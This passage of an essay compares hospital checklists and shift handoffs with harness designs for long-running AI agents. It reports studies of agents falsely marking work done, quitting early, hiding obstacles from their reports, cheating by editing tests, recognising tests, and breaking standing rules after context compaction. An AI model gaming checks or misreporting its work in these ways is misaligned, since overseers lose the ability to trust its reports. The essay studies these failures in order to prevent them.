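People may have ticked the boxes and done nothing else. Lucian Leape, who led the study of pharmacists on ward rounds, argued in an editorial that Ontario's hospitals had probably not really used the list, even though they reported almost perfect compliance. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Shauna Levy and colleagues, 2012) gives good reason to distrust such reports. Observers watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the items due before the incision. No team completed all 13 items, and the average was 4. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale that researchers have since developed to rate how well a team delivers the checklist, which a completed form does not measure.

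Box-ticking can't explain BetterBirth, where observers watched almost 5,000 births and saw the practices improve. There the weak point was probably the link between the items and the harm. For a single item, the benefit is roughly

reduction in harm = g × h

where g is the increase in the share of cases in which people really do the thing, and h is the extra risk of harm when they don't. An item that everyone already remembers has a g near zero. If skipping it seldom hurts anyone, h is near zero, and then even perfect compliance achieves little.

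Antibiotics before surgery score well on both. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which this measure alone reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. If that range applies here, the increase in timely antibiotics would account for somewhere between a quarter and all of the fall in infections they observed, from 6.2% to 3.4%. Pneumonia, which the checklist barely covers, did not fall.

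Deaths around birth depend more on skills and equipment. A checklist can remind a birth attendant to have a breathing bag ready, but it can't teach her to revive a baby or provide a surgeon. The items in a later trial were tied much more closely to one danger, heavy bleeding after birth. In *Randomized Trial of Early Detection and Treatment of Postpartum Hemorrhage*, Ioannis Gallos and colleagues (2023) gave birth attendants in four African countries a drape that measures blood loss and a fixed list of treatments to start as soon as the loss reached a certain level. With these, 1.6% of patients had severe bleeding, or surgery or death from bleeding, compared with 4.3% under usual care. Much of the benefit may come from the drape, because without it attendants have to guess how much blood a patient has lost.

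Even the eight-hospital study is not fully consistent with the idea that patients did better because teams carried out the checklist items. Haynes and colleagues recorded how often teams took all six selected safety measures. The table orders the hospitals by how much that rate rose.

| Hospital | All six measures taken, before → after | Complications, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
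| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |

The two largest improvements in complications came at hospitals where the combined measure did not change. At one of them, Hospital 5, teams never confirmed the patient's identity aloud or completed a sponge count before the checklist, and afterwards they never assessed the airway as the researchers required, so they failed the combined measure both times. But the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and the wound infection rate fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At the other hospitals, the overall complication rate fell from about 10% to 7%.

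Hospital 1's results are harder to explain, because its teams were already doing nearly everything on the list, including giving antibiotics, and complications still fell by 40%. Either the briefings and introductions helped, though nobody could measure their effect, or the improvement had little to do with the checklist. Haynes and colleagues call the mechanism unclear and acknowledge that people may perform better when they know someone is studying them.

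How a hospital introduces the list probably matters as well. The eight hospitals each had a local leader, training and permission to adapt the list to their routine, while Ontario's had a deadline. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) followed hospitals in South Carolina that could join a long programme of training and local adaptation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years in the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, but did not fall in the other 44. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run than those that don't, so the programme is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Support also has to continue. In BetterBirth, the gap in practice between the two groups shrank from 31 percentage points to 18 by the twelfth month, after the coaching had ended.

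Study design does not fully explain why the results conflict. Before-and-after studies tend to overstate an intervention's benefits, but the one in Ontario found no effect, while Norway's randomised trial found a large one. How researchers counted complications may matter more. The Ontario study used administrative records and found complications in under 4% of operations, whereas trained staff in the eight hospitals looked for complications and found them in 11% of operations at the start. The Ontario study would have missed any effect on unrecorded complications, although its records are unlikely to have missed many deaths. A checklist can probably prevent a fair number of complications where teams often skip something important, but the halving of deaths in the first study is a poor guide to what a well-run hospital should expect.

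### Whether agents follow written procedures

An agent can lose track of a checklist, although it doesn't get tired of using one. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that earlier models could lose the original request, or constraints set earlier, when a user redirected them mid-task. In tests on written procedures, most models made their first error early on, so a full context is not the only cause.

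The harness affects how well an agent keeps to a procedure. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) turned operating procedures from ten industries into more than 1,800 tasks. Agents that simply called tools completed 27% of the tasks, while agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action completed 48%. Current models would very likely do better, so the rates themselves are out of date.

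Splitting a request into separate criteria seems to help both the models that do the work and the models that judge it. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model turn each instruction into a list of requirements. A judge model scored each requirement separately, with help from small programs on requirements that code could check, and the researchers used the scores as the reward in training. This was the only method they compared that improved results on all five benchmarks, with gains of 3 to 6 points on the three they highlight. The benchmarks test single replies, so the result is weak evidence about runs of 100 steps.

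*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes the use of acceptance criteria in much longer work. An agent starting a new session would see that much of a half-built web application already worked and declare the job done. The engineers therefore had the agent write a list of more than 200 features in the first session, all marked as failing. In later sessions, it could change the marks but not the wording. This prevented most of the premature finishes, but the agent also marked features as passing without testing them properly. It did better once the engineers told it to try each feature in a browser, as a user would. The account is based on practical experience and includes no controlled comparison.

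A harness can also prevent the agent from stopping early. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating machine-learning papers and graded the results against detailed criteria developed with the papers' authors. Most models quit early, reporting that they had finished or could not solve a problem. The researchers then removed the option of ending early and told the agent to work one small step at a time. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% of the available marks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. A procedure that helps one model can hinder another, so a firm should retest its checklist whenever it changes the model.

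Premature finishing is still a problem. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of those models complained of unproductive loops and of tasks declared complete too soon. OpenAI attributed the complaints to some reviewers having missed last-minute improvements.

### When the agent ticks a box it should not

A false tick is worse than a blank, because the next session will rely on it. Some false ticks are fabrications like those found in audits of failed runs, and others come from leaving something out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses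 the problem under "Blocker Deception".

The models scored about the same as their predecessor on most of the other alignment tests, so this looks like a specific weakness in reporting. It closely resembles a junior nurse noticing a problem and keeping quiet. The effect of the added instructions is good evidence for including a direct question about obstacles in an agent's checklist, but weaker evidence that the answer will be complete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests like these to become more misleading over time, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that reports obstacles in a test may report them less reliably in real use.

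An agent may cheat to meet its acceptance criteria. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing the tests. On a set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it plainly to stop and report a faulty test. Stricter wording helped much less on repairs to real software, but giving GPT-5 a way to flag the task for a human reduced its cheating there from 54% to 9%.

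A checklist that accepts only "done" has the same defect as an impossible test, because an agent that can't do an item has no honest way to continue. Every item should also allow the answer "blocked", with a reason, and the harness should treat it as a request for help, not a failure. If answering "blocked" makes the whole run fail, the agent will have much the same incentive to overstate what it has done as an Ontario hospital that had to publish its checklist compliance.

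Asking for evidence also makes it harder to tick an item falsely. An agent can easily answer yes to "Have you checked the field map?", and nothing in the record could show that the answer was wrong. If the checklist instead asks "How many entries does each dropped field contain?", a program can compare the answer with the database. Where a program can get the answer itself, the harness should skip the question and run the program. A firm with an agent is much better placed to verify answers than a surgical team, since most of the hospital items depended on somebody's word.

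The list should still be short. Gawande suggests about five to nine items at each pause, because people start taking shortcuts when lists are longer. Agents have a related problem when their standing instructions grow with every incident, and OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit these instructions so they don't bloat the context. An item that the harness enforces takes up no context until the check fails.

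### A checklist for the billing run

The list below has eight items.

| When | Item | What counts as done | Can the harness enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Compare the brief with the firm's original request | A list of differences, or "none" | Partly: it can supply both texts and demand an answer |
| After step 30 | List every old field that the map drops | Name, number of entries, reason for dropping it | Mostly: a program can supply names and counts, but not judge the reason |
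| After step 30 | Ask the billing staff what each dropped field with entries means | A reply from a named person | Partly: it can hold the run until the reply arrives |
| After step 30 | Convert a sample of accounts and compare balances | Equal balances in both systems | Yes |
| Before step 91 | Compare balances for all accounts | Equal balances in both systems | Yes |
| Before step 91 | Make a second copy of the old records | A few records restored from the copy and read | Yes |
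| Before step 91 | Get approval for the deletion | Approval from a named person who has seen the two results above | Partly: it can block the deletion, but not make the person read |
| At each handoff and at the end | Report warnings, obstacles and unfinished work | An answer to every warning in the log, or "none" | Mostly: it can copy the warnings from the log, but not judge the answers |

The second item would probably have been enough. A program counting entries after step 30 would have found 3,112 in the R field, and it's hard to write a convincing reason for discarding them without finding out what they are. If the agent had written "unused" anyway, the third item would have sent the question to someone who knew the answer.

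The firm needs to choose the sample for the balance test carefully. Nobody knows yet that R marks a refund, so the firm can't set the harness to include refunds. It can set the harness to include several accounts for each field and code in the old records, which would bring in accounts marked R even though nobody knows what the letter means.

The last item covers the warning that a session dismissed at step 44. If the warnings had been copied straight from the log, the session could not have left this one out of its report. It could still have answered "field unused, see note", wrongly ticking the item in good faith. Someone at the firm should therefore compare a few completed items from each run with the record, as Levy's observers did in the operating room. They should start with the items marked "partly", since a program has already tested the others.

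## Writing the handoff note

The first session's note, written after step 30, stated a guess about the R field as fact and left out the negative refund from step 8.

A handoff transfers information and responsibility for unfinished work from one person or agent to another. The receiver has to act on the note, usually without having seen what it is based on. An omission gives the receiver nothing to question, so it can be harder to catch than a false statement, which may contradict something they find later. Hospital staff hand over patients at every shift change, and researchers have measured how much information is lost and tested ways to preserve more of it.

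### How information disappears along a chain

In *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (2005), David Pothier and colleagues had nurses pass on the details of 12 simulated patients through five handoffs. When the nurses only spoke, all the information was lost after three handoffs. When they took notes, 31% was passed on correctly after five. When they spoke and handed over a typed sheet, almost nothing was lost. A later experiment from the same group, *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), found the same ranking, with 2.5% of the information retained by speech alone, 85.5% with notes and 99% with a printed sheet.

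Losses compound across handoffs, as the risk of error does across steps. The 31% corresponds to keeping about 79% at each handoff, and the 85.5% to keeping about 97%. Few people would notice a 3% loss at a single handoff, but after five handoffs the total loss is about 15%.

The sheet works because every nurse gets the original text. The next nurse can still read whatever the last one forgot, so the losses don't build on each other. This was easier in the simulation than it would be on a ward, because the simulated patients didn't change between shifts. Somebody has to update a real sheet, and each update can introduce an error.

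Language models also lose information when they relay it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested this by having models repeatedly edit a document and then reverse the edit, so a model that made no errors would end up with the original. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored below 60% after 50 round trips. That is an average loss of about 1% per round trip, although more of the damage came early. Irrelevant documents in the context lowered scores by up to 4% after one round trip and up to 8% by the end, so a short test would understate the benefit of removing them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes similar distortions in news articles that models repeatedly translated into another language and back.

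Readers may not notice when rewriting has damaged a note. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either an original text or a version that AI had rewritten 100 times. They rated the rewritten versions as more polished and credible, even though those versions conveyed less accurate information and fewer points of view. How well a handoff note reads is therefore a poor guide to how much information it has kept.

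No model in these experiments had to continue someone else's work, and an agent that writes a note doesn't rewrite every document it has read. Still, the results suggest the same remedy as the typed sheet. Facts that have to stay exact should be copied, and the model should write only what isn't yet recorded anywhere else, such as its plans and doubts.

### The five parts of an I-PASS handoff

I-PASS is a structure for handing over hospital patients, with one part for each letter. The table shows the day team's I-PASS handoff to the night team for the woman with the suspected kidney infection.

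| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How closely the receiver needs to watch the patient: stable, watcher or unstable | Watcher |
| Patient summary | What happened, what the team thinks is wrong and what it has done | Fever and pain in the side since yesterday; probable kidney infection; antibiotic due at 8 pm; urine culture not back yet |
| Action list | What the receiver has to do, and when | Take her temperature at 10 pm; look up the culture result |
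| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If her blood pressure drops, call the senior doctor and reconsider the diagnosis |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and asks questions | "So I'm watching her blood pressure overnight. Has anyone asked about allergies?" |

The severity comes first because a night doctor may take over dozens of patients and needs to know which ones need attention first. The contingency plan passes on some of the day team's judgement, which the receiver could not easily reconstruct from test results. This plan is also easy to leave out. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* examined handoffs by 30 doctors who had worked through simulated night-shift cases. Of these doctors, 84% mentioned no possible complications when handing over a patient with fever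 and low blood sodium.

The last part gives the receiver a chance to find a gap in the note. In the example, the triage nurse forgot to record a penicillin allergy, so no summary based on the triage form could have included it. A question from the night doctor could still reveal the allergy before the 8 pm dose.

SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is a shorter structure that nurses often use to phone a doctor about one urgent problem. It ends with a request for a decision, but in its basic form it has no place for contingency plans or the receiver's reply.

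The hospitals that first tested I-PASS introduced the form as part of a much larger program. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review by the US government's health research agency, lists the other parts: a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and simulation, a computer module, training for senior doctors, tools for observing handoffs and giving feedback, and a campaign to change the hospital's culture.

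### What changed in the hospitals

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested the whole programme with trainee doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals. Between the 5,516 admissions before the change and the 5,224 after it, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or about one fewer event for every 70 admissions. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

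The study had no control group, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall. Adverse events that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions. This counts against the idea that the children were healthier in the second period, or that the researchers had become worse at finding harm. But three of the nine hospitals saw no significant reduction in errors, and AHRQ notes that one hospital had more errors afterwards. Medication errors and hospital infections did not change.

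AHRQ rates the evidence that I-PASS improves outcomes for patients as moderate. The rating would have been low based on study design alone, but the reviewers raised it, partly because the theory is sound and similar methods have worked in fields such as aviation. Nearly all the favourable results come from the people who developed I-PASS. Studies by others more often found no benefit, though many of them measured less sensitive outcomes, such as readmissions, and may have left out parts of the training. Neither of the two randomised trials found a significant effect on patients, but *One chance to get it right* reports that in one of them, run in Argentine children's intensive-care units, staff passed on critical information better and needed no extra time.

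The evidence for SBAR is weaker, and AHRQ rates its strength as low. In one earlier review, five studies found significantly better outcomes, but a third of the studies found no benefit. In a German trial across seven intensive-care wards, doctors used either an extended version of SBAR on a tablet or a dummy checklist about things like vaccinations and insurance. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked for randomised studies of different styles of nursing handover and found none that qualified.

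Better notes don't always lead to better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports on two hospitals that built an I-PASS template into their electronic records, introduced it by email and sent regular reminders. Eighteen months later, eight of the nine tracked elements appeared significantly more often in the notes, but readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly. The study had about 2,000 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and the hospitals had skipped most of the original I-PASS training.

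Stenquist and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate. This distinction matters more for agents than for doctors, because a harness can enforce a complete template from the first day by refusing any note with an empty field, but it can't check as easily whether the entries are true. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, that listened to simulated handoffs from surgery to intensive care and filled in a 38-item checklist. Its notes contained an average of 3.6 errors, and wrong entries were more common than missing ones.

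### Four kinds of agent handoff

| Handoff | Who writes the note | What the receiver can see |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A model, when the context reaches a set size | The summary and perhaps the latest steps |
| New session | The outgoing session | The note and any files it left behind |
| Subagent | The main agent writes the brief and the subagent writes the report | What the other one wrote |
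| Return to a person | The agent | The agent's report and anything else the person opens |

Compaction is the easiest handoff to overlook, because the run continues and nobody has decided to hand anything over. Using a subagent involves two handoffs, and a garbled brief can spoil the work before it starts. When an agent hands work back to a person, it often needs one decision, which suits SBAR. An agent could tell the billing manager that it can't finish the field map (situation), that 3,112 old records contain an R that the brief doesn't explain (background), that it suspects the field is unused but hasn't confirmed it (assessment), and that it needs to know what R means before it converts anything (recommendation).

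Agents have a clear advantage over hospital staff here, because a day nurse goes home but a harness can keep the full log for the receiver to search. An engineer can even restore the old session from a saved state and ask it a question. The note therefore doesn't have to contain everything, as long as it shows where to look. It also has to show why the receiver should look, and the word "unused" suggested to the second session that it didn't need to.

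Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares an agent's sessions to shifts of engineers who arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Even with compaction, the agent would try to build too much at once, run out of context halfway through a feature and have to guess in the next session what had happened. In Anthropic's design, the agent uses the first session to write a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the application. In each later session, it reads the progress file and the history of code changes, starts the application and tests its basic functions before adding anything. It then works on one feature, saves the change with a description and updates the progress file.

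The opening test is probably the part most worth copying. It checks directly whether the last session left the application working, so an error in the progress file does less harm. The engineers report that the design helped, again without a controlled comparison.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Whoever writes a summary has to guess what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) studied failures caused by compaction in coding and web research, and about 90% of them were omissions. In one, an agent had three candidates for a first name that fitted several clues. The summary left out Tom, the right answer, and the agent never returned to it. In another, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in a second. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program.

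Normally, the agent stops during compaction and then continues from the summary. After that, its behaviour can't reveal what is missing, because it depends on the same summary. The system in the study, also called Slipstream, avoids this by letting the agent carry on with the full context while another process writes the summary:

1. The agent takes its next few steps, on average two in web research and almost four in coding.
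2. A judge model compares the summary with those steps. It asks whether the summary would lead to the same plan, and whether it contains the facts that the agent has just used.
3. If something is missing or distorted, the system repairs the summary before the agent starts to rely on it.

Slipstream raised the success rate in every comparison, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points in coding (the largest gain was from 22.0% to 30.8%) and by 1.3 to 4.6 in web research. In a coding test with one of the models, a version that ran the two processes side by side but accepted every summary did about as well as ordinary compaction, so the improvement came from checking the summaries. Most of the gain remained when the judge had only two or three billion parameters. The agents ran on two small open models, and stronger models may write summaries that need less correction.

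The method works only for information that the agent uses soon. In coding, 88% of the errors appeared within three steps of compaction. The warning about the R field came 14 steps after the handoff, so a judge that compared the note with steps 31 to 34 would probably have found nothing wrong. Slipstream also tests whether a summary matches the agent's reasoning, not whether the reasoning is right. The reasoning in the first session treated the field as unused, so a note that did the same would have passed.

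### Keeping rules out of the summary

Standing rules are especially easy to lose, because an agent may not need them for a long time. Companies often state such rules, like a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, in an ordinary message or a memory file. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether these rules survive compaction. Each trial gave an agent a rule, then a long series of harmless tasks, then a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule.

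None of the seven models broke a rule that was still in the context. After a single compaction, they broke rules in 30% of trials, and the two worst models did so in 59%. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when the rule was missing. To confirm the cause, Chen edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules in 60% of trials when the summary omitted them and in none once Chen restored them. It also broke none in a long, uncompacted context, so length alone did not cause the violations.

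The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A firm that tests only the model doing the work could miss this effect if its harness uses a different model for compaction.

Violations of rules specific to one company, such as a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. An agent can therefore do well on a general safety test and still lose its employer's instructions.

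The 30% figure is probably too high for a harness that allows longer summaries, because Chen deliberately kept them short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. But most of the results come from a single compaction, and a long run may have many. In a test with four rounds, violations reached 78%. Pothier's nurses showed a similar chain effect.

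The remedy is for the harness to store the rules separately and copy them word for word into the context after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. It didn't make the agents overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of the permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the full context. Putting the rules in the system message, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, worked equally well when the harness did not compact that message.

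Pinning requires a rule that somebody can quote, such as "Do not delete the old records without approval." Whoever writes the brief is responsible for turning general expectations, such as being careful with customers' data, into explicit rules so that they can be pinned.

### Combining the log with the worker's account

Someone who writes a note from memory will get some of it wrong, while a log contains only what a system recorded. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*. Thirteen people played a game set on something like a hospital floor, fetching items and carrying messages for five patients. After ten minutes, including an interruption halfway through, they had to stop and write a report for a successor. The game's log recorded where they had gone and what they had picked up and delivered, but not what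 the characters had told them.

The researchers' system turns both accounts into short factual statements and matches them. It flags contradictions and removes statements that later events have made obsolete, such as a patient's need for a medicine that has since arrived. A language model then writes the note. Bishop and colleagues scored each note by how much searching it would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. The table gives the median for each source, in units of search effort. GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, wrote the combined notes in the table.

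| Note | Search effort saved | Effort wasted on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own report | 159 | 136 |
| Log and report, combined by the system | 549 | 46 |
| Log and report, given directly to the model | Not significantly different from the system's | 180 |
| Log only | Significantly less than the system's | 0 |

The players' reports added useful information to the system's notes, but they also introduced most of the false statements. Whether the reports were worth including depends on how much harm a false statement does. When the researchers counted wasted effort three times as heavily as missing information, notes from the log alone did better than notes that combined the log and the reports. They treat that result as descriptive because they chose the weight themselves.

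A stronger model made the system largely unnecessary. When GPT-5.6 Terra received the log and the report directly, it did about as well as with the system's help, and its median for false statements was zero. For a firm with a current model, the practical lesson is to give the note's writer the log rather than rely on the writer's memory. Nobody in the study used the notes to continue a task, so the scores only estimate how useful the notes would be.

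Notes that listed everything the system knew saved about as much effort as notes limited to outstanding needs and where to find things, but used many more words. Advice, such as a suggestion to deal with one patient at a time, made up about 35% of what the players wrote, but it didn't count towards the score. An agent's log usually contains every tool result, so it covers much more than the game's log did, but it can't supply advice. The agent's own account is therefore most useful for its intentions, its reasons and anything it found odd.

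### Getting the receiver to answer

A receiver who has to respond can find problems that the sender didn't see. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) followed 200 nursing handovers and the errors in the next shift. Treatment errors were less common after handovers in which the incoming nurses took an active part, for instance by asking questions face to face. Careful wards may encourage active participation and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons, so the study can't show that participation prevented the errors. Doctors rarely restate a handoff unprompted, and in the simulation with 30 doctors, only one rephrased the information received.

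No comparable experiment with agents appears in this research, so the case for a read-back rests on analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a language model can repeat a page of text and still act against it, whereas a nurse who repeats a dose correctly has probably heard it correctly. A better test is to have the receiver apply the note. Before the second session starts work, the harness could prompt it to state what it will do first, what it must not do, which statements it would verify, and how it would respond to a particular event, such as a script that discards a field containing entries. A program or another model can compare the answers with the note, and the harness can send any open question back to the first session before that session closes.

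The questions take one extra step and may reveal that the note is ambiguous, but a receiver who has seen only the note won't be able to tell if it is wrong. The receiver should therefore also look at something the first session didn't write, as Anthropic's agents do when they start the application. For the billing run, that could be a few dozen old records chosen by a program.

### A note for the billing run

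Suppose the firm's original request included a rule that nobody may delete old records until the billing manager approves. The table gives a note for the handoff after step 30 and shows whether anyone has tested each part on agents.

| Part | Entry | Where it comes from | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing constraints | "Do not delete any old records until the billing manager approves." | The firm's request, copied by the harness | Yes, in the experiments on pinning |
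| Status | Watcher: the field map is complete but untested | The first session's judgement | No, borrowed from I-PASS |
| Summary | Every new field has a source in the old system; the map is in the project folder | The map file and steps 11–30 | Partly: Anthropic's progress files, without a controlled comparison |
| Observations | A test refund in the new system is −40.00; the old system contains no negative amounts; the R field has 3,112 entries | Step 8 for the refund; a program for the rest | Partly: Bishop and colleagues' use of logs, without a recipient |
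| Assumptions | The R field does not affect what customers owe; nobody has confirmed this | The first session's inference at step 17 | No |
| Action list | Ask the billing staff what R means; convert a sample and compare balances; then write the scripts | The firm's checklist | Partly: Anthropic's feature list, without a controlled comparison |
| Contingency plans | If a script discards a field that has entries, stop and ask; if balances differ, go back to the field map | The first session, with the first rule enforced by the harness | No, borrowed from I-PASS |
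| Read-back | The second session's first action, its limits and its open questions | The second session | No, borrowed from I-PASS |

Separating observations from assumptions would have helped this run most. In the original note, the first session had no reason to say how it knew that the field was unused. In the new note, that belief has to go under assumptions because no step in the log supports it. The observations also show side by side that the new system stores refunds as negative amounts and that the old one has no negative amounts. The first session never connected these two facts, which together imply that the old system must mark refunds in some other way.

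The first session might still have left out the refund from step 8, since it hadn't considered it important. A template with a space for observations can't make an agent recognise the relevant ones, so a program should supply as many as possible, such as the number of entries and the smallest and largest value in every field. A second session that looked at those figures could ask about refunds even if the first session's note didn't mention one.

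The contingency plan would have helped later, at step 44, when the script's warning led the second session to reread the note. The second session would have found an unconfirmed assumption and an instruction to stop. The first session could have written that instruction without knowing what the letter R meant, even while it still believed the field was useless.

An independent reviewer of the field map should not receive this note, since it contains the worker's conclusions.

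At the second handoff, after step 60, the harness should again copy the deletion rule from the firm's request, not from the first note, and a program should recount the entries. If the billing staff have explained the letter by then, the note can replace the assumption with their answer and the name of the person who gave it. The third session, which will load the records and delete the old copy, would then have the deletion rule in the firm's own words, even though it starts two handoffs into the run.

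## Deciding when to hand off

The first handoff in the billing run came between the negative refund at step 8 and the warning at step 44, so no session had both clues. Keeping the first session going might have avoided this. But by step 44 its context would have held 44 steps of output and its own wrong conclusion about the field, and agents tend to be less accurate in those conditions.

Hospitals face the same choice when a doctor has been working for a long time, between keeping a tired doctor who makes mistakes and bringing in a rested one who doesn't know the patient. Researchers have studied this in operating rooms, where one anaesthetist sometimes takes over from another, and in trials that shortened junior doctors' shifts.

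### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

An anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and manages their breathing and blood pressure until the surgeon has finished. In a complete handoff, the first anaesthetist leaves and does not return, and the second has to learn the case while looking after a patient who can't answer questions.

*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of handoffs between anaesthetists during surgery. The largest, by Jones and colleagues, covers 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. Ontario pays the replacement anaesthetist under a separate billing code, so the researchers could identify the 5,941 patients whose operations included a complete handoff. Within 30 days, 44% of these patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication,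 compared with 29% of the others.

Handoffs don't cause much of that gap. The operations with a handoff lasted well over five hours on average, compared with a little over three for the rest, and 42% of them were urgent, compared with 27%. Long, urgent operations are more dangerous and also more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's working day, so length and urgency are confounders, meaning factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. Jones and colleagues weighted the patients so that the two groups matched on factors including age, illnesses, and the type, urgency and length of surgery. The gap shrank from 14 percentage points to 7, or one more patient harmed for every 15 handoffs. Among patients with a handoff, 3.9% died, compared with 2.7% of those without.

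Researchers can adjust only for what the records contain. Suppose a surgeon runs into unexpected bleeding. The operation overruns, the anaesthetist's shift ends, and the patient does badly because of the bleeding. The records show how long the operation took, but not what went wrong in the third hour or whether it happened before or after the handoff. Since the factors the researchers could measure accounted for half the gap, it's quite possible that unmeasured factors account for some of the rest.

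Melanie Meersch and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by assigning handoffs at random. Their HandiCAP trial included 1,817 seriously ill patients having operations of at least two hours at 12 German centres. By Zou and colleagues' figures, the odds of death, readmission or a serious complication were 11% lower with a handoff (95% confidence interval, 28% lower to 10% higher). If the odds were 10% higher, Ontario's 29% rate would rise by about 2 patients per 100 handoffs, well short of the 7 that Jones and colleagues estimated.

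The trial's separate outcomes are less reassuring. Readmissions account for most of the apparent benefit. For serious complications alone, the odds were 2% higher with a handoff and could have been as much as 28% higher. The trial was also too small to settle whether handoffs increase deaths. If they did so by as much as the Ontario figures suggest, there would have been roughly 35 deaths in the handoff group and 24 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

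In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about pragmatic trials, Meersch described other limits. The trial left out nights and weekends, when fatigue and stress may matter more. German operating rooms also have two levels of anaesthetist, one in the room and a senior one who supervises three or four rooms. In Ontario, one physician typically looks after one patient, so a complete handoff there may remove more of the team's knowledge of the case. The researchers told the anaesthetists what information to pass on but left the method to each hospital's routine. A planned daytime handoff, with some guidance and a supervisor nearby, probably does little harm, but the trial didn't test handoffs by tired doctors at night.

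The other studies disagree with each other. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, a study of 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, found more deaths after a handoff at 30 days and at one year. Studies of children's surgery and of general inpatient surgery in the United States found no significant increase in harm. Zou and colleagues combine eight studies into a 44% higher risk of death or complications. This figure is hard to accept because only one of the eight, with 927 patients, reports an adjusted estimate that high for the combined outcome, and most of the others range from an 11% lower risk to a 9% higher one. The average should not be higher than nearly all the estimates it combines, so some of them may not have been adjusted.

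One of the American studies, by Terekhov and colleagues, also looked at short breaks, after which the first anaesthetist came back. The odds of death or a major complication were about 7% lower in operations with a break. The study was observational, so it has the same weakness as the Ontario result, but it suggests that a short break may give some of the benefit of rest without losing what the first doctor knows. The closest equivalent for an agent is to give a subagent a messy job, such as reading 50 failed scripts, so that the main agent's context stays clear.

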